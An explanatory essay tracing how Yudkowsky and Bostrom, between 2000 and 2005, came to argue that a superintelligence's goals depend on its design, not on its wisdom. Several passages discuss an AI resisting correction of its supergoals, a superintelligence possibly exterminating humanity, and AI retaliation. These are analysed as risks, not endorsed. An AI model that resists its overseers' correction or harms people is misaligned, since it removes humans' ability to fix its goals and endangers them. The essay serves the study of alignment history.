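# Early statements that a superintelligence's goals are fixed by its design, 2000–2005

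## What people expected of superintelligence around 2000

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In 2000, a small circle of writers and programmers, most of them in touch through internet mailing lists, expected one within decades and argued about how it would behave. Some of them thought that a machine wiser than any human would also be morally better. Between 2000 and 2005, two members of the circle, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, came to argue that greater wisdom would not guarantee this, because a superintelligence's goals would depend on how people built it, including any mistakes they made.

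The definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it has any experiences. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are worse than a human brain at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation.

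Most of Bostrom's paper is about when superintelligence might arrive. He estimated the computing power of the human brain at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second and, by extrapolating the growth in processor speeds, concluded that supercomputers would reach that range between 2004 and 2024. He expected the software to come from imitating the brain, and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough to do this in about fifteen years. After that he expected a feedback loop in which AIs help to build better AIs. He wrote only a few lines about motives. He called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that a superintelligence would not harm people, and he expected that development would probably continue even without that guarantee.

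Yudkowsky expected the last stretch to go much faster. His usual scenario starts with a seed AI, an AI designed to improve its own code and so raise its own intelligence. Each improvement makes the program better at finding the next one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design document, Yudkowsky (2001) thought a very rapid rise was most likely and advised designers to plan for one that takes weeks or hours. The machine would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". If he was right, the machine's goals would matter more than anyone else's, and there might be very little time to correct them.

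### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Much of the early discussion took place on the Extropians list, a mailing list started in 1991. The extropians were enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and they discussed subjects from molecular machines to cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. In the early years only paying members could read the list, they could not copy its messages to outsiders, and nobody kept an archive. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was horrified to learn this from a fellow subscriber, since he counted the list's members among "the most intelligent people on the planet". Because the early messages were not archived, the earliest surviving statement of an idea from this circle may not be the first.

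In February 2000 Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4, short for "Shock Level 4". *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the website Timelines, dates the list's first message to 6 February. According to a former subscriber's *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky had argued on the Extropians list that most people cannot think coherently about future technology that lies too many "shock levels" above what they already know, and he wanted a place to discuss the most shocking kind. The main subject on SL4 was artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full breadth of human ability. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over going through the basics again.

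Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. They used "Singularity" to mean the point in history at which technology produces an intelligence greater than the human one. The organisation has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. According to Timelines, the Institute's tax returns for its first years give its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital, was Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, however powerful it becomes. Annual returns are written after the year they cover, so this wording may be later than the founding. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the original aim simply as speeding up the development of AI.

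Yudkowsky was twenty when he helped found the Institute. He was mostly self-educated and had no university post. In 1998 Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher six years older, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose aims were close to those of the extropians. He finished his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000 and went on to teach at Yale.

### Supergoals and subgoals

The argument about a superintelligence's motives relies on a distinction between supergoals and subgoals. A supergoal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A subgoal is something an agent wants only because it expects it to lead to a supergoal. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a commuter who opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do a job, and does the job to make money. Most people want money for some further reason, so the chain continues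 until it reaches something they want for its own sake. If the commuter loses the car keys, taking the train replaces driving as a subgoal, but the reason for going to work stays the same.

In Yudkowsky's model, a subgoal gets all its value from the goal above it. In his example, a mind rates the future it predicts if it does A at 23.75, and the future it predicts if it does not do A at 8.94. Doing A is then worth the difference, 14.81. If another event, E, has an 83% chance of leading to A, E becomes a subgoal worth 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If A loses value, E loses value in proportion, and if the mind finds out that E does not lead to A, E is worth nothing to it. Better information can change everything in this network except the value at the top, which the calculation takes as given.

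The scheme fits human beings badly and is better suited to describing a machine that somebody might build. One could look for a person's supergoals in declared principles, in emotions or in pleasure and pain. Yudkowsky saw no clear way to choose among these, and wrote that the phrase "godawful mess" came to mind. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) used the same pair of terms.

### The benevolence inference

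The hopeful view of superintelligence rests on a short argument, which one may call the benevolence inference:

1. A smarter mind knows better what is right.
2. A mind that knows what is right acts on it.
3. So a superintelligence will be good.

Some people, including Yudkowsky for some years, believed that a superintelligence would act morally because it would understand ethics better than humans do. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence almost implies this better understanding. An intellect that surpasses the best human minds in general wisdom should also surpass them in ethics, if it is possible to be better or worse at ethics.

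The idea that a superintelligence would do what it knew to be right drew support from experience with people. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a message to the SL4 list, Yudkowsky (2004) partly blamed his earlier mistaken belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences on his parents and others, who had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He had thought they were wrong about human beings, and still did in 2004, but defending that view had set him up to believe, wrongly, that superintelligent machines would be benevolent too.

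An example that Yudkowsky devised for another purpose helps to explain why intelligence and goodness might go together in humans. The Driverfolk, who live on an imaginary planet, have two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, that fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties value human life and want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. If they are honest, reliable accident figures would settle the dispute and fewer people would die. The Driverfolk would have learned only which side to drive on, since they already cared about human life, but an onlooker could easily conclude that knowledge had made them good. Real moral disputes are seldom this simple, but the people in them usually share much of this concern for others, so it is easy to overlook.

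Without the shared concern, the inference fails at the premise that a mind which knows what is right will act on it. In later texts, Yudkowsky and Bostrom deny this premise, but they object much less to the idea that a smarter mind would understand ethics better. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky granted that a more intelligent machine would have more intelligence to apply to learning what is Friendly, but added the condition "if the AI wants to acquire Friendliness". He treated getting a machine to want this as a separate engineering problem from getting it to learn, and thought only the first problem was peculiar to his field.

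His model of goals explains why the condition is there. If one machine wants a wet sponge and another wants a burnt one, but both confuse fire with water, the first will set its sponge alight and the second will drop its sponge in a bucket of water. Once they learn the truth, the first will use the bucket and the second will use matches. Learning the same facts makes each machine better at getting what it wants, but doesn't bring their goals any closer together. On this model, facts about right and wrong work the same way. A machine may learn in great detail what people consider cruel, but what it does with that information depends on the supergoals it already had.

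An old reply, which goes back to Socrates in Plato's dialogues, is that someone who does wrong does not really know what is right. The word "know" can be used this way, and then knowledge of the right leads to right action by definition. But this makes it harder to believe that a superintelligence would know what is right. Skill at science, planning and prediction no longer gives much reason to expect it, because knowing now includes caring, and whether the machine would care was the original question.

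A defender of the inference could also hold that some moral truths motivate any mind that understands them. Yudkowsky defined "objective morality" as a set of purely factual statements that would convince any general intelligence to pursue a particular supergoal, even an intelligence with no preferences. A stronger version would have to convince an intelligence with directly opposed supergoals. He judged such a morality "probably nonexistent". He thought he could prove this, but did not quite trust the proof because it would also rule out a first cause of the universe. He also listed the discovery of an objective morality among the crises that a Friendly AI might have to survive. His rejection of the inference was therefore a judgement about what is likely, and he wanted a design that would cope if he was wrong.

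### Two senses of "fixed"

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article, pointed to the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, which turn on humanity for reasons of their own. The film villain and the benevolent sage both rest on the assumption that motives come with a mind and nobody has to put them there. Yudkowsky met this idea so often that he answered it in a list of frequently asked questions. Asked whether AIs would decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's, he replied "What goals?" and asked where they would come from.

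He answered that a superintelligence's goals come from its design. Bostrom also traced the danger to the design when he wrote that the builders of the first superintelligence "might make a mistake and give it goals" that lead it to wipe out humankind. In this sense, a superintelligence's goals are fixed by design if they are determined by what the builders put in, on purpose or by mistake, even if the builders didn't want or foresee the result.

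"Fixed" can also mean unable to change, which is a different claim. A thermostat's initial setting is fixed by design when the manufacturer sets it to 73 degrees, but the owner can still turn it down to 68.

A seed AI is meant to rewrite itself, so its goals could hardly be unchangeable. When Yudkowsky addressed how to keep it from modifying its goal system, he wrote, "You don't!" He compared the machine to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but did not, because he cared about people and could see that an evil Gandhi would hurt them. A machine that considers changing its supergoals has to judge the change by its present supergoals. If these are good, it will want to avoid a change for the worse. Unfortunately, by the same logic, a machine that is quite certain of a bad supergoal has a motive to resist anyone who tries to correct it.

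Yudkowsky still expected a Friendly AI's philosophy to develop after it first ran, and he hoped that it would find its programmers' unconscious prejudices in its own code and delete them. Whether it looked for prejudices, and what it counted as one, would still depend on what the programmers had built. Accidents are the exception, because a stray particle of radiation can flip a bit in memory and alter a goal without the programmers or the machine causing the change. Yudkowsky asked for designs that could survive such faults.

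## Yudkowsky's early belief in benevolent superintelligence

Yudkowsky at first inferred that a superintelligence would be benevolent. In *Sites* (1996), a message to a mailing list, he announced *Staring Into the Singularity*, a web page he had written as a teenager. He wanted it to convey the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", and he thought it futile to discuss life after the Singularity. He also gave readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

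These two ideas fit together badly, since it is odd to hurry towards something that nobody can foresee. But Yudkowsky thought he could foresee one thing, that superintelligences (which he called "Powers", after Vernor Vinge's novels) would be ethical. A subscriber using the name Twirlip did not see how he could be so sure. In his reply of 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky conceded that the claim sounded like worship, but said it was based on "20K of thinking about goal-based cognitive architectures" (twenty kilobytes, or a few thousand words).

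### How a machine would find its own goals

The argument starts from the chain of subgoals and supergoals. The links are worth checking, because crossing the room for a tissue is pointless if one is within reach. Yudkowsky thought that a smart enough mind would check all of them automatically, including the last. In humans the chain usually ends in an evolved goal, such as getting rid of an itch, or in one the person learned growing up and never questioned. He held that the evolved goals were simply products of evolution and had no justification.

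Yudkowsky defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself. He compared it to the First Cause of the universe, and saw no more reason for one to vary between observers than the other. He thought a Power that questioned all its goals would arrive at this concept. If it could not yet work out what the goal was, it would try to find out, as he was doing. As long as this search, or its result, could override the built-in goals, "the Power will be ethical". He therefore advised against giving a machine anything like the Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories, because doing so might backfire badly.

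The argument depends mostly on the proviso about overriding, which Yudkowsky (1998) defended at length in *Singularity Analysis*. He imagined an AI with some arbitrary goals and some rational ones, all of which have to survive as it rewrites itself again and again. He argued that only the rational goals are supported by everything else the AI knows, and that if the arbitrary goals fade out at any stage, nothing will bring them back. Yudkowsky thought that truths would survive this process better than lies, and that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He gave an 85% chance that, at least for AIs that humans could design, there is a point beyond which the rational goals are certain to win. Even if there was no such point, he was nearly certain that they would win in practice. He wrote that people who expected to go on enjoying chocolate as superintelligences were engaged in wishful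 thinking.

This is a better argument than the bare claim that wiser minds are kinder. The weak premise in the inference from intelligence to benevolence is that a mind which knows what is right will act on it. Yudkowsky did not need to assume that this knowledge has a special power to motivate, because on his account every competing motive would fail under examination, leaving only the justified goal.

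In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a machine that rewrote itself to eliminate its arbitrary goals, but he had not shown that it would. A machine drops a goal for lack of justification only if someone has built it to reject unjustified goals. His Gandhi comparison of 2001 depends on the opposite view, that a machine modifying itself would protect the goals it already had.

### Why it seemed right to build one anyway

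Yudkowsky did not know whether life had a meaning. In *Singularity Analysis* he gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence finding all goals worthless and no longer doing anything. He had an argument for going ahead regardless. In February 1999 he presented it to Bostrom as the way a machine could start choosing without any initial goals.

If no goal has real value, every action is worth zero. If p is the probability that at least one goal does have real value, an action that would be worth V in that case has an expected value of pV. Suppose that, if anything matters, one action is worth 10 and another is worth 4. Their expected values are 5 and 2 if p is 50%, and 0.1 and 0.04 if p is 1%. The first action is better in both cases. By this reasoning, someone who thinks that life is probably meaningless should act exactly as if it had a meaning.

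The calculation does not reveal what matters, and Yudkowsky expected the machine to work out the next step from its general knowledge. If it knows that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, it has a reason to think about the unknown goal. Human beings might not be clever enough to find the answer, so their corresponding step was to create something that was. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote, "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors", and he gave the same role to every other technological species in the universe.

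In 1996 Yudkowsky had concluded that the Powers (superintelligences) "will be ethical and they won't knock us off". By September 1998 he was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it (*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, 1998). He admitted in *Singularity Analysis* that when he made the original prediction he hadn't had the faintest idea what "ethical" meant. He saw excellent arguments on both sides about whether superintelligences would need atoms and whether they would value humans, and the arguments changed from month to month.

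Yudkowsky wrote that his commitment would stay about the same if the probabilities of the dark outcomes were anywhere between 0% and 90%. He reasoned that if human lives had objective value, an ethical superintelligence would know it and act accordingly. If they had none, he saw no ethical reason to object to losing them. This reasoning is consistent, and it would have let him build a machine that he thought quite likely to kill everyone.

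He also had a more practical reason. He expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, to lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed to develop a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before such a war could happen. "Our choice is between destruction and the unknowable", he wrote in October 1999. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he added that a superintelligence can at least have a conscience, which a superweapon can't. He objected to delay as well, because 150,000 people were dying every day and he hoped that a superintelligence would end death. Even if a superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

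The practical case requires a fair chance that the superintelligence will spare people, but it doesn't require an objective morality. The inference that a superintelligence would be benevolent made that chance look fair without any work on the machine's goals. Anyone who gives up the inference has to weigh the danger of building a superintelligence too late against the danger of building the wrong one.

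### Objections from other subscribers

In September 1998 Yudkowsky's "Prime Directive" for AI programmers was never to let "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the machine. He regarded a moral rule as a coercion if an AI could not have worked it out by pure logic, and predicted that such a rule would drive the AI insane. The writer Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that it would be suicidal to take this as permission to add all the coercions one liked. This did not answer Broderick's question, because the programmers would still have to identify the arbitrary goals using only their own judgement.

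Bostrom responded "What?!?" to the claim that a machine would derive the same goals whatever its starting point. He suggested giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value. He said that if there was an objective morality, they could discover it and change their values. Yudkowsky said he could live with this outcome but worried that goals imposed on a machine would clash with those it derived for itself.

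Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), he compared two imaginary machines with nearly the same architecture and the same precautions, such as "Don't harm humans". The one he assigned to Bostrom starts with an unjustified goal of maximising joy, and either doesn't check goals for justification or exempts this one from the check. Yudkowsky's own machine has no imposed goal. It works from the hypothesis that something is worth doing, and in this version he linked that unknown something to pleasure. The two machines make the same choices at first, but then each redesigns its goal system. Yudkowsky's machine can keep its goals because they follow from things it still believes. Bostrom's machine may mistake the joy goal for a leftover of the old design and drop it, and after that, Yudkowsky wrote, "Lord knows" what it would do. In *Summary* (1999), he concluded that anyone who wants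 a machine's goals to last must justify them to the machine, even if all goals are ultimately arbitrary.

He meant this as a case against imposing goals, but in both machines the builders decide whether the machine checks justifications and what it takes as a sign of the good. Yudkowsky had nearly conceded this the day before, when he wrote that an AI might believe in objective morality, in subjective morality, "or even whatever the programmers tell it to", depending on how it reasoned and what it knew. He still thought that initial goals were unnecessary and that a superintelligence would largely ignore any it had.

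In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), Dan Fabulich, another subscriber, found the gap in the argument that meaninglessness cancels out. He objected that there are more possibilities than "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all". Some goals might have value only to the agent who holds them. If so, the second term in the sum above is not zero. People in a world without objective value still have lives and plans that matter to them, and a superintelligence that ends those lives takes away everything they value. Whether one should build the machine then depends heavily on the probability of living in such a world.

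Later the same morning, Yudkowsky replied that his goal system assumed only that one option in each choice was "most correct", and that Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. He had "decoupled" the system from objective morality. This may save the design, since the machine still has a way to choose. But it removes the reason to expect the machine to be good, because the option most correct to the AI may be terrible for everyone else.

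### From default goals to Friendly AI

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky listed superintelligences with human-programmed goals as a "very slightly plausible" scenario and warned that nobody must try to create one. By 14 September 2000, unlike two years earlier, he believed that programmers could give an AI default goals to use if there turned out to be no meaning of life. Samantha Atkins, another participant in the discussion, had argued that the central value of any value-driven system is most likely hard-wired or arbitrarily chosen. Yudkowsky rejected "hard-wired" as an engineering impossibility but called the rest "one of two possibilities".

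Yudkowsky's belief that such a mind would be stable rested partly on his own experience, which is slim evidence about a machine. When he had thought interim goals were enough, he had professed no others. Since then he had adopted one set of goals in case morality was objective and another in case it was subjective, and this gave him "some confidence" that an AI built the same way would not revert to the older scheme. Still, he had now given the programmers a job he had previously told them to leave alone, and he said he needed to write a web page about Friendly AI.

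Yudkowsky intended to write a small supplement to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design paper for a seed AI. By 18 April 2001, when he announced a draft in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, it had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the size of the rest of the paper. The next day he revised *The Singularitarian Principles*. In the revised text, he recalled having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and that this would take the form of kindness and love. He still marked the first belief "probably true", but marked the second "unknown". He wrote that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". He would not hope for anything that went against an ultimate good if there was one, but if there was none, he would choose a future of endless growth for every human being.

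In June 2001 Yudkowsky published the finished version as *Creating Friendly AI*. By then he had stopped relying on the benevolence inference. He expected the AI's goals to depend on its builders' work, and he treated objective morality, which his whole argument had once depended on, as a possibility to plan for. He still left the question open. In January 2002 he wrote that nobody could be sure that "What is the meaning of life?" has no real answer without first understanding how evolution had accidentally produced creatures who ask it, and added that he had to update his FAQ.

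### His later explanations

In the SL4 message of December 2004, Yudkowsky traced his mistake to his parents' cliché about intelligence and morality. He did not blame the arguments on the Extropians list, and supposed that he would have made the mistake without them. This memory is hard to check, and his arguments in the 1990s were mainly about how goals are justified. But one passage in *Singularity Analysis* fits his account. To show that rational goals defeat arbitrary ones, he pointed to a long tradition of slightly more intelligent humans who replace the goals that evolution gave them, and offered himself as an example. He was reasoning from clever people to machines, the kind of step he regretted in 2004.

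Yudkowsky gave a more philosophical diagnosis in 2008, in autobiographical posts on the blog Overcoming Bias that are now on LessWrong. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he wrote that his embarrassing error had been to take "a mysterious view of morality". In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he wrote that his supposedly formal argument had wrongly equated what is right with whatever an argument could compel every possible mind to accept. He had assumed that if no such argument existed, nothing was right or wrong, so he left out the cases in which a superintelligence feels no obligation to do anything. But killing everyone can be wrong even if no argument would persuade every possible mind that it is. Fabulich had argued against the same two-way choice in 1999 on different grounds.

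The phrase "inevitable benevolence", which Yudkowsky used in 2004, is a good description of his view in 1996 but a poor one of his view in late 1998, since by then he thought that a perfectly ethical superintelligence might kill everyone. He also simplified the dates in his 2008 posts, where he credited his younger self, "Eliezer1997", with both the belief and the formal argument for it. He was already defending the belief in December 1996, and he spelled out the formal argument for Bostrom in messages from February 1999. He also recalled in 2008 that even in 2002 he had not been sure the old plan would have failed, and this does match the doubt he expressed in January 2002.

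## Creating Friendly AI (2001): why human motives would not appear by themselves

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer relied on a superintelligence to work out the right goals for itself. In *Creating Friendly AI* he argued that motives such as resenting its makers, looking after itself or returning kindness for kindness would not appear in a machine by themselves, because they are products of human evolution and a machine has no such ancestry. People tended to expect these motives because they drew on films or their experience of other people. To avoid calling an AI "he" or "she", Yudkowsky borrowed the pronouns "ve", "vis" and "ver" from a novel by Greg Egan.

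In April 2001, Yudkowsky announced an "open commentary" draft of *Creating Friendly AI* and asked people to check its FAQ before sending comments. In May he separated it from the design paper in which it had started. On 15 June the Singularity Institute released version 1.0, along with guidelines for developing Friendly AI.

The book opens with two endorsements. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and chief technology officer of the company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI" that he had read in many years. K. Eric Drexler, who wrote the nanotechnology book *Engines of Creation*, credited the Institute with starting to fill in one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. Authors choose their own endorsements, so these are weak evidence of what readers in general thought. The questions Yudkowsky collected from mailing lists are better evidence of what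 people found hard to accept. The most common question was what happens if an AI's subgoals overthrow its supergoals. He also printed two nearly identical versions of a conversation about human instincts in machines that he said he kept having.

### How value flows through the goal system

His answer to both depends on his model of goals, in which only supergoals have value of their own. In his worked example, doing A is worth 14.81 more than not doing it, and event E, with an 83% chance of leading to A, is worth 12.29. A itself gets part of its value from a further goal, B. If the value of B changes to 10, the change passes down the chain:

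| | Before | After B changes to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Future with A | 23.75 | 19 |
| Future without A | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| Gain from A | 14.81 | 10.06 |
| Value of E | 12.29 | 8.35 |

E has no value of its own, so it loses about a third of its value even though nothing about it has changed.

The figure of 12.29 assumes that A has no chance of happening without E. If A had a 10% chance anyway, E would raise its probability by only 73 percentage points and would be worth 10.81. Because an event's value depends on the difference it makes, value passes only from effects to their causes, not between things that merely tend to occur together. Value also does not always pass all the way along a causal chain. A sleeping pill leads to sleep, and sleep usually leads to a clear head in the morning, but someone who wants a clear head has no reason to take a pill that leaves people groggy.

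In the strictest version, which Yudkowsky called a "cleanly causal" goal system, the mind contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal is then a belief that one thing leads to another. With enough computing power, the mind could judge each possible action directly by how well it serves the supergoals, so subgoals are a way to save computation. The chess computer Deep Blue counted pieces because it could not follow every line of play to the end, but pieces have value in chess only as a means of winning. In the design Yudkowsky proposed, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and even self-improvement has value only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good.

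Such a system can do without some things that look essential in people. Imagine an AI in a dark room with a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. Its goal is to hear a loud noise, which it assigns a value of 100. During a thunderstorm it notices that flashes of light come before loud noises, and it becomes 80% confident that the flashes cause them. If they do, a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time. Flashing the monitor has a value of -1, and there is a 1% chance that real lightning will strike anyway. The expected value of flashing the monitor is 74.24 higher than that of not flashing it, so the AI tries it and hears nothing.

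The AI's theory was true in 80 of 100 possible worlds, and in 76 of those 80 the AI would have heard a noise. The silence leaves 4 worlds in which the theory is true and 20 in which it is false, so the theory's probability drops to 4 in 24, or about 17%. Another flash is still worth trying, by a margin of about 15. After a second silence, the probability is about 1% and the margin is slightly below zero, so the AI stops. A person would have stopped out of frustration, but the AI can stop at a sensible point without it because each failure is also evidence against the belief that made the action seem worthwhile.

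### Motives as products of selection

Yudkowsky used a story about a blob to explain why the human goal system is much less orderly. The blob drifts in a primeval sea until a chance mutation makes its membrane pulse, so that it swims at random. This wastes energy but carries the blob away from the crowd to places with more food, and soon the swimmers outnumber the rest. The blob does best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit, and a later mutation makes it change direction when the water rises above 83 degrees. The threshold then falls to 81. The blob now behaves as if it wanted to stay cool, although nobody planned this and the blob has no representation of the temperature it is heading for.

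Yudkowsky imagined an adding machine that benefits from reaching the number 67. It adds 5 to 62 and 4 to 63, so an observer would naturally conclude that its goal is 67. But it adds 8 to 61. The machine has only separate reflexes, each of which helped its ancestors, and it has not yet acquired the right one for 61. Yudkowsky took the general point from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers".

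Human motives came about in the same way but have many more parts. When a person is hit, adrenaline flows, the hands form fists, and other instincts limit the response to what onlookers will accept, such as a punch rather than a gunshot. Yudkowsky called this a complex functional adaptation, meaning a set of parts that work together to do something useful. Natural selection can assemble one over millions of years because each small addition helps some ancestor survive or reproduce. He thought a complex adaptation was no more likely to materialise in source code than pizza was to grow on palm trees, because ordinary programming has no such history.

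A machine will therefore lack a human motive unless some process has built it in. Yudkowsky was unconvinced by the reply that motives might simply "emerge" in any sufficiently complicated system. Since selection already explains why people have them, he thought anyone who expects them to emerge in a machine should describe specifically how.

One of his examples shows how specific the conditions can be. Four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. One admits that he wants the privileges. Another wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone. A third also wants to serve the tribe, and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do much better than the others. The fourth wants the privileges and lies about her motives and her ability. The third candidate gathers the most support, because he can make grand promises without showing signs of lying. Over many generations,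 selection will therefore favour people who honestly overrate themselves.

Reproducing this tendency in an AI would require competition and cooperation between AIs, politics in which they could lie, and something like facial expressions that reveal what each really believes. Yudkowsky argued that without these conditions, an AI is as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of an arbitrary tadpole as in favour of itself. He conceded that this was not strictly true, because a malfunction is more likely to make an AI overvalue part of its own mind than a tadpole.

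This concession points to a limit of the argument, which is strongest for elaborate motives such as vanity or resentment because they need many parts. A simple goal needs much less explanation, and a single mutation was enough to make the blob swim. A bare command to preserve oneself is far simpler than human selfishness. A careless programmer or an unlucky fault could conceivably produce one, and the comparison with pizza does not rule this out.

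### A punch on the nose

Yudkowsky applied the argument to retaliation because it is easy to recognise as a human trait. He imagined someone punching a young AI on the nose. An AI with no social knowledge would notice that a fist had hit its nose and decide not to stand there next time. An AI that knew a little about people would infer that the punch was deliberate and that standing elsewhere would not help, since the fist would follow. It would then try to find out why the attacker did it. It might ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it ought to punch itself from time to time. Once a programmer had explained that it need not punch itself, it might ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

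Hitting back is a much less obvious idea. By itself, it only injures a human being, which the AI has no reason to want. To see the point, the AI would first have to understand that the attacker was after *it*. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model that traffic. If someone who hates technology removes one gigabyte, the AI can tell that it will now predict traffic jams less well. But it has no built-in tendency to divide the world into "me" and everything else, so it may not guess that the attacker meant to hurt the AI rather than its memory chips or the city's traffic.

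The AI would also have to understand that two parties can be opponents, each wanting what the other does not, which it might learn from chess. Finally, it would have to know that people are less likely to hit someone who they think will hit back. This made retaliation useful to human ancestors, but people can feel the urge to retaliate without knowing why it was useful. An AI without the urge would have to decide to retaliate by reasoning, and might well decide against it, since a crowd that saw a machine hit a human would probably want to destroy the machine.

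A young AI might therefore choose to retaliate, but it would not feel a need to. Yudkowsky calls retaliation "just another subgoal" for such an AI, so it would have no leftover desire to retaliate if doing so stopped serving its supergoals.

The book's summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, makes the stronger claim that the instinct to retaliate "would not exist in AI unless explicitly programmed in". Yudkowsky allowed for other ways an AI could come to retaliate. He thought a rather stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, though it might just as easily try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and complain that the attacker no longer loved it. A seed AI, which can rewrite its own code, could certainly give itself a reflex to retaliate instantly.

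### Why the AI would turn down an instinct

He kept having the same conversation about this last possibility. The other person would grant that a machine starts with no instincts, but would point out that retaliation (or whatever the example was) is sometimes useful and that an instinct is faster than reasoning. They would conclude that a self-improving AI would install the instinct, which might then make it do something terrible.

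Yudkowsky replied that speed matters much more to people than to computers. Neurons work at about 200 steps per second. Even with a great deal of parallel processing, that is too slow for a long chain of thought before a fist lands, so people need ready-made responses. Natural selection also had to produce instincts first, since general intelligence came much later. He imagined an AI running on thirty-two processors, each performing two billion steps per second. Once it had worked out when to retaliate, it could repeat the reasoning in perhaps a hundredth of a second. An instinct would save it about a millisecond, because most of the computing goes into moving the arm or finding the right words.

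To gain the millisecond, the AI would have to accept worse decisions. Suppose its supergoal is to reduce traffic jams and it retaliates only when this will mean fewer jams. With an instinct to retaliate, it would also do so when this causes jams. To decide whether to install the instinct, it compares the futures it expects with and without the change. It still aims to reduce jams when it makes this comparison, so it counts the extra jams against the instinct, even though its altered future self might be content to cause them. A Friendly AI would likewise reject a dangerous instinct because it would count the harm to people against it. Bostrom later made a similar argument that a superintelligence's goals would be stable.

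The AI's foresight matters more than the figures for processor speed, despite their place in the reply. If instincts saved the AI a great deal of time, it might install several, but the benefits of each would still have to outweigh the drawbacks, judged by the supergoals the AI had at the time. If the AI cannot predict how an instinct will behave in unusual situations, it may install one that it would have rejected with better information.

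Yudkowsky saw a related danger in habits. An AI that is asked "What time is it?" every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 may get used to starting its answer with "six", and so give the wrong time at 7:13. He thought an AI would normally regard such habits as defects and try to prevent them. But a habit that affected its decisions about changing its own goal system could be catastrophic, so he wanted the AI to check every such decision consciously.

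### Selfishness as something added

Many people who accepted that a machine would have no urge to hit back still expected it to look after itself, and Yudkowsky found this expectation one of the hardest to correct. He used "selfishness" to mean any goal system centred on the agent itself, which includes more than greed. He argued that evolved creatures have such goal systems because selection acts mainly on individuals. Organisms competed with each other, and what helped one to multiply was usually something it did for itself. Humans share most of their goals in outline, but each person's goals centre on that person.

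An AI has no such history. *Creating Friendly AI* compares an AI to a creature with a good mental map of its surroundings on which its own body does not appear. If someone pointed at it and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it. An AI's view of what matters could likewise leave out the AI itself. A young Friendly AI might care a great deal about the people around it, but if someone asked about its own welfare, it would reply, "The welfare of what?" An older AI would understand the question but be no more inclined to care about its own welfare.

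The AI would still need to know about itself, since many of its plans would involve improving its own code or looking after its own hardware. But its code and hardware would matter to it the way Yudkowsky's computer mattered to him. He relied on his computer constantly, yet did not treat its welfare as a goal.

Yudkowsky attributed human selfishness to natural selection, not to the goal system's role in deciding what is valuable. He argued that if that role were the cause, a goal system would value only itself, whereas people value the whole person, which is the unit that reproduces. He concluded that self-centredness is something added to a mind, so a mind can lack it without having had anything removed. An unselfish AI therefore differs from a person who has given up his own interests for the sake of others, because it has no such interests to suppress and none that could later re-emerge.

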